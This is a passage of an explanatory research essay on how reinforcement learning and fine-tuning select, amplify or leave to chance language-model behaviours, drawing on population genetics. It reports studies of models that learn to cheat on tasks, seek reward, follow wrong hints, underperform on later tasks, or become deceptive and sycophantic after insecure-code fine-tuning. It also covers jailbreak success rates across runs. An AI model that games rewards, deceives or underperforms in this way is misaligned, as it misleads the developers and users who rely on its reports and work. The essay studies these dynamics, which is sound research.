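A moderately rare method did not disappear. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90 percent of the problems suitable for forward reasoning, the model reasoned forward about 90 percent of the time and still used the backward method for the rest, with nearly perfect accuracy. Ten percent is far above the range in which the two-action model predicts serious trouble.

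Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can produce really new strategies. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studied the question in an artificial grammar, where the contents of pretraining were known, and its title implies that the answer is yes. Composition could get around the sampling problem if training rewards the parts separately. A strategy that needs two independent steps, each with a probability of 1 percent, appears in one attempt in 10,000, and it stays rare if nothing rewards the individual steps. If easier prompts first raise the probability of each step to 50 percent, the combination appears in one attempt in four.

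For behaviors common enough to measure, starting frequency and reward together seem to predict a good deal of the change during reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) studied a model that had completed supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers before reinforcement learning begins. The report measured how common each behavior was and how much more reward it earned, in units of the standard deviation within a group. It then predicted the change in each behavior's frequency with a replicator-type equation, the kind that population geneticists use for variants under selection. The equation predicted better than starting frequency alone, because reinforcement learning sometimes changed a behavior's frequency dramatically.

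A replicator equation lacks the two-action model's extra factor of *p*, but the two may apply to different ranges of *p*. The Beam developers took their measurements from a few dozen groups of attempts. At 16 attempts per group, that would be several hundred attempts, and a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably not appear in any of them. The equation's success is therefore weak evidence about very rare behaviors.

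### When two behaviors earn the same reward

If two equally fit variants make up 60 and 40 percent of a population, neither gains on average, and drift eventually fixes the rarer one in 40 percent of cases. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the more common of two equally rewarded actions can systematically gain at the other's expense, as it does in a toy model that the research group Geodesic published in 2026.

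The model chooses among several actions, each with its own logit θᵢ. The probability of an action is

pᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / (sum of e^(θⱼ) over all actions),

a rule known as the softmax. If action *i* earns reward rᵢ and the average reward is R, gradient ascent changes the action's logit by

η·pᵢ·(rᵢ − R).

The last factor is the action's advantage, and pᵢ is there because the model learns about an action in proportion to how often it takes it. Now let actions *a* and *b* earn the same reward *r*. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is θₐ − θ_b, and subtracting one update from the other shows that it changes by

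η·(pₐ − p_b)·(r − R).

As long as the model sometimes does something worse, *r* is above R. If *a* is more common than *b*, the ratio therefore grows, which widens the difference between their probabilities. The growth stops only when the worse actions have disappeared and R equals *r*. If two actions are equally worse than average, the sign reverses, and the more common one becomes less probable relative to the other.

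The effect can be large. Suppose that *a* starts at 30 percent of attempts and *b* at 20 percent, both with a reward of 1, and that the remaining 50 percent fail and earn 0. By the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, *a* makes up about 82 percent of attempts and *b* 17 percent. If the task is harder, so that *a* starts at 3 percent and *b* at 2 percent, they reach about 94 and 5 percent by the time failures have fallen to 1 percent. The initial ratio is three to two in both cases, but the preference for *a* has longer to grow on the harder task. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the starting tendencies, because both behaviors earn the same reward.

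A head start can outweigh a real difference in reward for a while. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but could also cheat in a way that always works. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If 5 percent of attempts are honest, 1 percent cheat and the rest fail, the average reward is 0.05. The honest logit then rises by 0.0375η per step and the cheating logit by only 0.0095η, so honesty's lead grows. Once nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts earn little more than average and cheating begins to gain. In this example, cheating eventually becomes dominant. A developer who stopped training earlier would see an honest model, but its honesty would come from its starting tendency and the length of training, since the objective favored cheating.

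When two equally rewarded actions start out equally common, the full gradient keeps them equally common. But training estimates the gradient from samples, and a group might contain five attempts that use one action and three that use the other. The update then favors the first action, making it more common in the next group on average and so more likely to be favored again. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with identical starting points ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. The differences were smaller with larger groups and smaller steps.

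We can estimate how strong a starting preference must be to survive this noise. If the advantage r − R stays roughly constant while one action pulls ahead, chance tends to decide the winner when the starting log ratio is below about

√(η·(r − R)/G),

where G is the number of attempts per step. With G at 16, an advantage of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.018, so a preference of a few percent is enough to make the outcome fairly predictable. With a step size of 1, the preference would need to be well over 18 percent. Near-ties are therefore the case in which replicate runs should disagree most.

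These results depend on details of the training. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model, usually based on a measure called the KL divergence. If β is the strength of this penalty, the policy that best balances reward and penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β).

Two actions with equal rewards then keep their original ratio exactly. A long enough run with such a penalty should preserve a preference of three to two, while the same training without the penalty would amplify it. But the penalty does little to preserve an action with a lower reward. At a β of 0.1, a reward difference of 1 changes the ratio by a factor of about 22,000.

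In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) provide evidence that probability also concentrates in real language models. They grouped a model's attempts into strategies according to whether an update that reinforces one attempt also reinforces the others. On math problems, these groups largely matched recognizably different solution methods. They proved that, under certain assumptions about step size and attempt length, GRPO and two related methods come to favor a single strategy for each question with high probability. In their experiments with two families of models, accuracy first improved, then dropped abruptly as alternative strategies became inaccessible. These results support the general picture of self-reinforcing concentration, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about equal rewards, because strategies for difficult math problems usually differ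 in how often they succeed.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns that a convention established before reinforcement learning can disappear quickly if no reward covers it, even while reasoning improves. Before that stage, the model answered in the script of the user's language more than 93 percent of the time. The warning seems to conflict with Geodesic's account, on which such a dominant habit should become stronger. The likely explanation is that attempts with and without a habit can earn different average rewards even if the reward function doesn't check for it. If a model reasons slightly better in English, attempts that switch to English earn more reward, and the convention declines although nobody intended to penalize it. To find out whether a behavior is neutral, a developer would have to compare the average rewards of attempts with and without it, because reading the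 reward function doesn't reveal such indirect effects.

### Equal in training, different elsewhere

A reward usually depends on what a model does and not on why. Geodesic extends the toy model to patterns of reasoning, including some that lead to the same action in training but to different actions elsewhere. In one pattern, the model completes the task because the user wants it done. In another, it does so because completing the task earns reward. A third pattern is ineffective. Each pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the equation for equally rewarded actions applies unchanged. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different initial mixtures of the first two patterns were indistinguishable during training. Outside training, the runs diverged depending on which pattern had been more common at the start.

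Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) appear to have published the first proof that reinforcement learning favors the more common of two equally rewarded variants, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each a way of responding to every prompt, and let training change only the policies' weights. They prove that the weight of every policy with less than the maximum reward falls to zero, and that among policies tied for the maximum, the ratio of a more common policy's weight to a rarer one's keeps increasing.

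They then built language models that approximate such a mixture. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 1,500 transcripts to respond as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question labeled A or B. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model chose each name about half the time. Barzdukas and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers.

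The model came to respond as Alice almost every time, including to questions labeled B. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65 percent, while its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero. These figures are averages over five random seeds. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Larger models showed the same pattern, as did a version in which one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

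This experiment tests whether inferior policies disappear, but not the claim about ties, because Bob earned no reward on questions labeled A. Alice and Bob are also artificial characters, and the fine-tuning linked each one's behavior on the two labels far more tightly than a model's ordinary habits are probably linked.

Even so, the experiment shows that selection can shape a disposition that training never samples. Reinforcement learning included no questions labeled B, yet it raised the model's chance of refusing them from even to nearly certain. The objective determined this outcome through a correlated behavior. Agential prediction would still have failed, because a model that pursued reward for correct answers would have answered the B questions too. Selection can therefore produce a disposition that does not serve the objective in the situation where it appears.

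Barzdukas and colleagues constructed another model from policies that treated tasks differently according to the year in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 corrected the underperformance for that year but did not change performance on tasks from 2027. If a deployed model had such a disposition, developers could continually train it on recent tasks and it would still underperform on tasks from later years.

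### Varied training and general strategies

If a habit helps with only one kind of task, training can reinforce it only when that task comes up, whereas a habit that helps with every task can be reinforced in every attempt. More varied training should therefore strengthen selection for general strategies relative to specialized ones, much as a gene that an organism uses constantly is under stronger selection than one it rarely uses.

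The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how variety could have this effect, and leads to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, each attempt uses either explicit reasoning about the reward or a local skill suited to the environment. Both approaches improve with use and can eventually reach the same level. Reasoning about the reward becomes more common across attempts when it currently scores better than the local skill. Practice in one environment also improves performance in others, to the extent that the practiced skill transfers.

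In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out better and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster. Otherwise the local skill prevails, and the model may earn high reward without ever representing the idea of reward. With many environments, transfer adds up. Suppose that practice in one environment produces 10 percent as much improvement in each of the others for the general skill, but only 1 percent for local skills. With N equally similar environments and a fixed total amount of practice, the rate of improvement in each environment is proportional to

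(1 + (N − 1)·c) / N,

where *c* is 0.1 for the general skill and 0.01 for the local ones. If both would learn equally fast in a single environment, the general skill learns 1.7 times as fast with 10 environments, 5.5 times as fast with 100, and 9.2 times as fast with 1,000. The ratio can never exceed ten, the ratio between the two rates of transfer.

*Physics of RL* finds that a general strategy with a lower starting probability needs a greater variety of environments to outcompete local skills. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments required by a roughly constant factor. The overall trend was the same in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and similarity, provided that reasoning about reward was better on average than the local skills and transferred at least as well.

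The prediction depends on that condition, which could easily fail. One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested that task-specific motives might make the best strategy more obvious and easier to learn than reasoning about reward would. Another pointed out that the model includes no penalty for general reasoning, which may be wasteful if every environment requires the local skill anyway. The model also assumes that improving one skill doesn't help the other, which *Physics of RL* describes as unrealistic. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 followed its grader more closely later in training. This is compatible with the prediction, but they compared stages of one run and did not vary the diversity of the tasks. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the same framework to separate a model's actions from its motivations, and urges humility about predicting how a change in training will affect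 the motivations.

Testing such a hypothesis requires a way to measure what makes a trait more or less common during training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce one called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies training pressures so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team reports verifying the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. In related work, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that Price's equation accurately described how features inside a model changed during GRPO.

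If more varied training favors general strategies, the number of rarely sampled situations is a poor measure of how much of a model's behavior is unselected. The coding model might never encounter a failed backup in training and still handle one with a general strategy that training on thousands of other tasks had reinforced. With narrower training, its response would depend more on tendencies left over from pretraining.

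## Experiments that repeat the same training run

A developer who wanted to know whether training determined how the coding model handles failed backups could train it again. Replicate runs use the same starting model, data and objective, and differ only in random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed usually fixes these choices. Every run should end up with the same behavior if the objective determines it, but the runs may differ if the objective leaves it open. Some variation is normal even for behaviors that training shapes closely, so the test needs a baseline for how much variation to expect, like the one biologists have for populations.

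### How far chance alone would spread the runs

Suppose a biologist splits a population into isolated lines, and selection doesn't affect a certain trait. Drift then moves each line's average by a random amount every generation. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters* models this step as having a mean of zero and a variance equal to the inherited part of the trait's variance divided by *Ne*. The steps are independent, so their variances add up. After *t* generations, the variance among the lines' averages is

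h²·σ²·t / Ne,

where σ² is the variance of the trait among individuals and h², the heritability, is the share of it that parents pass on. This is Russell Lande's neutral expectation. Because the variance grows in proportion to time, lines need four times as long to spread twice as far.

*The influence of spatially heterogeneous anthropogenic change on bill size evolution* applies the formula to Savannah sparrows over about 120 generations, from 1895 to 2015. With a heritability between 0.1 and 0.55 and an *Ne* between 30,000 and 300,000, drift would typically move the average bill size by only 0.6 to 5 percent of a standard deviation, so a much larger change must have some other cause.

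If selection pulls a trait back toward an optimum, the trait's average still wanders, but only within a limited range. The variance among lines therefore levels off instead of continuing to grow. A biologist can learn more by measuring the lines at several times than by measuring only the final spread.

A spread smaller than the neutral expectation is harder to interpret. *Phenotypic Variation across Chromosomal Hybrid Zones of the Common Shrew* compared neighboring races of shrews and found differences of 0.18 to 0.32 standard deviations, while drift was expected to produce differences of 0.3 to 8.5. Interbreeding may have kept the races alike, but the prediction may also have relied on the wrong heritability, population size or length of separation.

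Nobody seems to have derived such a baseline for the behavior of trained models, but the illustrative model of gradient noise described earlier implies one. Take a parameter that common examples disturb at random without pushing it toward any particular value. After *t* steps, its variance among replicate runs is

η²·τ²·t / B,

where η is the step size, B the batch size and τ² the variance of the interference. Training steps replace generations, and the batch size appears where *Ne* did. With the values used earlier, the runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and it goes on growing, whereas a parameter that matters to a tenth of the examples settles at 0.023.

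Real training would depart from this formula in predictable ways. Developers usually reduce the step size during a run, and if the step size falls steadily to zero, the final variance is a third of what the formula predicts. Probabilities also can't go above one or below zero, so the spread in a behavior's frequency can't grow forever.

### Runs that agree only on what training tested

The best-known experiment that repeated the same training run used BERT, an early language model from Google that developers adapted to particular tasks by fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

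Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the kind used in training, and two copies gave the same answer 93 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies assumed that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This shortcut fails for "The dentist thanked the pilot," which does not imply "The pilot thanked the dentist." The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on five types of sentence for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

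| Type of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The first four rows look like behavior that the training objective did not determine. The standard test did not include the passive sentences either, yet all 100 copies failed on them. The copies probably learned the shortcut because it worked on most training examples, and it happened to dominate on the passive sentences. Runs can therefore agree on an untested behavior because training rewarded something correlated with it.

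McCoy and colleagues suggested that the scatter arose because many solutions fit the training data equally well, and later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled these sentences relatively well and the copies that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. Moving between the two groups means passing through parameter values with a higher loss.

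This process differs from the one Lande described. Under drift, the runs would gradually diverge. With two basins, chance probably determines early which one a run enters, and training may then refine either solution thoroughly. Variation among the finished models doesn't distinguish the two processes, but measurements during training might.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind. They distinguished this from cases where the training objective conflicts with what developers want. If a shortcut improves the score, every run should learn it and fail in the same way, so the objective alone can't explain why identically trained models fail differently.

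Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and 0.3 points on ones with altered brightness. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always make accuracy vary much between runs.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely the models' associations between gender and professions matched American employment statistics. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' scores on the similarity task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Every model picked up the association to some extent, so its direction seems to have come from the data and much of its strength from chance. Judging by the paper's statistics, differences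 between the five pretraining runs explain about 30 percent of the variance, and the fine-tuning seeds explain most of the rest.

Some of the measured variation between models comes from chance in the test. If every finished model had exactly a 50 percent chance of reporting the failed backups, and a tester tried each model 100 times, the measured rates would still have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. McCoy's ranges are far too wide for chance in the test to explain.

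### Refusals and other conduct in recent models

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. This fits the idea that low exposure leaves more to chance, although rare words may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Small models never fully converged, even late in training, while larger ones moved closer together again after an earlier period of divergence.

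A smaller experiment shows the contrast between a trained behavior and an incidental one in the same models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs that taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent across the three. The training did not control this behavior, even though leaving out the line causes problems for users.

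Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, on refusals, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They took models with a billion parameters from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds. They measured how often each of about 3,200 prompts succeeded on each of the 150 resulting models, then calculated how closely these results agreed between pairs of models.

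| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining shows that much of the pattern of which prompts succeed was an accident of one run, which all later copies inherited. A developer who repeated only the safety training would find almost perfect agreement and might conclude that the objective had determined the pattern. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the new models agreed with the old ones only slightly better than models from a different seed did. Even with the same seed, tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations were apparently enough to change the pattern.

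The overall success rate of jailbreaks was more predictable than which prompts worked. The pretraining dataset explained 49 percent of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run 32 percent and the safety training seed 19 percent. As with the traits that Devi and colleagues modeled, the details seem more arbitrary than the general form.

Fine-tuning on unrelated material can change refusals by an amount that varies between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions with the safety-related questions removed, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every combination, the model fulfilled substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent depending on the seed. Random variation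 in the answers to the 440 test requests should have a standard deviation of no more than about 2 percentage points, so it probably doesn't account for the whole range.

Two models that behave alike may also respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last part of their data. All the branches received the same instruction training and the same later update, but some lost more of their tendency to refuse than others. Similarly, biologists have observed laboratory populations whose movement stayed much the same while the genetic variation behind it diverged. Such hidden differences could matter if the environment changes. Agreement between runs on a behavior is therefore weak evidence that they will still agree after further training.

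Training runs that start from the same model can produce similar results even when the reward doesn't determine the outcome. *What am I, if not an AI?* used reinforcement learning to reward two models for not describing themselves as AI, without specifying what they should claim to be. Mistral 7B described itself as a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B produced more varied characters, mostly working-class people from rural America. The reward didn't depend on religion or class, so Mistral's consistency presumably reflects tendencies it had before this training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen such tendencies even when other answers would earn the same reward. Similarly, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that human-like biases in judgment varied moderately with the fine-tuning seed, but their averages over seeds resembled the original model's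 biases.

### Runs that choose their own reward

The runs differed most in an experiment where the model set its own reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with two billion parameters, 60 times for 600 steps each. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, and some were moral dilemmas. The model answered each prompt 16 times, then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. GRPO used these ratings as rewards. In half of the runs, when the model was asked for a rating, it was also told that it was in training and could use the opportunity to shape itself. In the other half, it was only asked for a grade.

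The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two produced quite the same result. One model wrote that it loved the universe, another wrote like a Party loyalist, and a third wrote hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China, and many claimed to have feelings. Some of those claims are weak evidence, because many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question. Most versions were still fairly consistent from one question to the next. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

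The reward differed between runs because each model rated answers according to its own current tendencies, so these personas should not be treated as neutral traits that drifted apart. If chance made a model slightly more inclined to use mystical language early in training, it could rate mystical answers higher, which would make them more common and perhaps raise their ratings further. GRPO would magnify even small differences in rating when the other ratings in the group were uniform. Selection within each run may therefore have been strong, but it favored different traits in different runs.

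Even weak feedback of this kind could make runs differ much more. Suppose each step adds a random amount to a model's leaning toward some style and also enlarges the existing leaning by 0.5 percent. After 600 steps, the runs would be spread about eight times as widely as they would be from the random steps alone. Their variance would also grow at an increasing rate, whereas under neutrality it would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Zhong tested the models every 50 steps, so the published transcripts might be enough to tell which pattern occurred. A cleaner comparison would replace the self-ratings with random numbers from the same distribution, which would remove the feedback but keep the noise.

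Feedback does not always make the outcome unpredictable. In another 2026 project, a researcher fine-tuned models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to prefer risky gambles or write insecure code, and then put them through several rounds of selection. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The difference between the average of the chosen answers and the average of all the answers is what breeders call the selection differential. The researcher estimated it as

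spread × agreement,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers and the agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. If the answers have a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher than the average. The rule needs no further constant because the best two of six normally distributed candidates lie on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one.

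Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The researcher then simulated runs with added noise to account for the limited number of sampled answers, the imperfect prediction of the judge's choices and the inexact effect of training. The final values of the simulated runs had a standard deviation of 0.387, close to the 0.370 of the real ones.

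This is probably the most direct use so far of population genetics to predict how a model's values change over time, but it mostly involved strong selection. In a nearly neutral case, the agreement or the spread would be close to zero, leaving only the noise. The forecasts were worst when the judge's agreement with the value changed during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their seeds, such changes raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others. Something similar may have happened in Zhong's experiment, where the model was its own judge.

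### Varying exposure and reward separately

None of these experiments varied how often a behavior comes up independently of how much it affects the reward. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest. It trained three models by five methods on eleven data mixtures, and repeated the runs on political party preferences with three seeds. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. But these figures are for questions the training covered, so they provide little evidence about behavior that training seldom reaches.

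Three seeds are also too few to measure scatter. In the Greek experiment, the estimated standard deviation of average test scores was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With 60 runs and the same estimate, the interval would be about 3.7 to 5.4.

A better experiment would use a habit with two equally good versions, such as ending a certain kind of answer with either a summary or a question. Researchers could make the choice arise in 10 percent, 1 percent, 0.1 percent or none of the training prompts, and independently set the difference in reward between the two versions to 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Running each of the 16 combinations with 60 seeds would require 960 training runs, which is realistic only for a small model.

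The reward should favor the summary in half of the runs with a reward difference and the question in the other half. If both halves end up with the same habit, the starting model determined it, even if the runs agree closely. If the halves differ, the reward had an effect, and the variation within each half measures the role of chance. Repeating the experiment with several independently pretrained models would reveal chance features of pretraining that all runs from a single model inherit.

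The theory of conditionally used genes predicts that the effect depends only on the product of exposure and reward difference. A reward difference of 0.1 in 1 percent of prompts should have the same effect as a difference of 0.01 in 10 percent. GRPO might break this rule because it rescales rewards within each group, so the experiment should include a method that doesn't. The researchers should also test the models throughout training. If the scatter keeps growing when the product is small but levels off when it is large, the product at which the pattern changes would be an estimate of the drift barrier for that form of training.

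## Experiments on how training one behavior changes others

Because of interference, leaving a behavior out of the training data does not isolate it from training. If training routinely shapes behaviors that it never exercises, a disposition's rarity in training is a poor reason to call it unselected, and the comparison with nearly neutral genes is much weaker.

Breeders know that selecting for one trait can change others. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Selection for sensing vibrations may have similarly shrunk the eyes of cavefish.

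### Traits that rise with the reward

Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer use Belyaev's foxes as an analogy in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, which measures hitchhiking during reinforcement learning. They apply Price's equation by treating each possible answer to a prompt as a member of a population. An answer's fitness, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If *s* is how strongly an answer shows some trait, the average level of the trait changes by

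Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones contain a table. A training step raises the share of correct answers to 60 percent and does not otherwise favor tables. Then ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, and the share of answers with a table rises from 50 to 52 percent. If every answer became correct, the share with a table would stop at 60 percent.

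The first experiment was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 steps of GRPO, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that none of the answers showed could not spread.

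In this simulation, each prompt has its own logits, so training on one prompt never affects the answers to another, and the answers to a prompt that never came up would stay as they started. The simulation therefore leaves out the coupling between prompts, which matters most here, and only experiments on neural networks can show how strong it is.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer next trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options. Some runs had no suggested answers. In the others, each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned a reward. Each run lasted 100 updates, and the researchers used three seeds per condition. Afterwards, they gave the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured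 how much its answers followed the suggestion.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, the effect stayed near zero. The rewards explain this pattern, because guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average and always following the hint earns the hint's accuracy. Following hints is therefore neutral compared with guessing at 25 percent accuracy, but it doubles the reward at 50 percent. At 10 percent, a model could earn 0.30 by guessing among the other three options, but this small gain apparently had little effect in 100 updates.

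Following hints therefore worked well in training if the model found the arithmetic hard, which it probably did, since it was small and had at most 16 tokens per response. In the test, following hints guaranteed a wrong answer, so the habit the model had learned from being rewarded for correct answers now made it less accurate.

Price's equation matched the final change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. But calculating ω requires the model from after the update, and the researchers say the equation accounts for past changes and does not forecast future ones. A forecast would also need to predict how the correlation between the trait and the reward will change during training.

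In the third experiment, which again had only three runs, researchers tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features. They followed five features that were positively correlated with correct answers at the start, five that were negatively correlated and five that were uncorrelated. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterward. The uncorrelated features stayed roughly level.

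The small changes in the uncorrelated features don't look much like drift. In a version of the experiment that trained every layer of the network, the researchers measured how much each feature changed because the model gave different answers. Over the first three updates, this part of the change was negative for all five uncorrelated features in both of the first two runs. Most of these drops were between 0.01 and 0.06, compared with changes of roughly 0.1 to 0.85 in the other features. Random drift should have raised some features and lowered others, with a different pattern in each run. Shorter answers might explain the drops. A feature's score was its highest activation anywhere in the answer, so if training shortened the answers, features unrelated to the reward would tend to score lower.

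A feature's correlation with reward doesn't always predict whether training will raise or lower it. One feature was among the five most positively correlated with reward, yet its overall level fell. Changes in the model's answers raised it by about 0.10, but it also came to activate less on the same answers, which lowered it by about 0.15.

### From insecure code to bad advice

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, but spillover can also reach situations that have nothing obvious in common with training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant gave users insecure code without being asked to and without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues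 (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65 percent on prompts that evoked a coding context.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The educational dataset contained the same insecure code, so the spread of a habit of writing bad code can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for insecure code gives the assistant an innocent reason to write it, and that without such a request the examples imply malice.

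The training objective did not directly favor praise for Nazis, and the training data included no conversations containing it. Comparison with the controls shows that the content of the data still caused the change. The data don't need a recognizable connection to the trait. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can acquire violent tendencies from another model's data that never mention violence, so a developer who searched such data for violent content would measure zero exposure.

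Later replications confirm that emergent misalignment happens but show that it varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior. They used 3,202 test items, leaving out those from the same field as the training data. They divided each change in a behavior by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent of answers is a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

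| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift, so the bad answers were responsible. But the different kinds of misbehavior did not all increase together. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose a lot and almost nothing else changed. Training on the insecure code that produced the original result led to almost no misaligned answers on the original eight questions, averaged over these models, although discrimination increased by 0.18.

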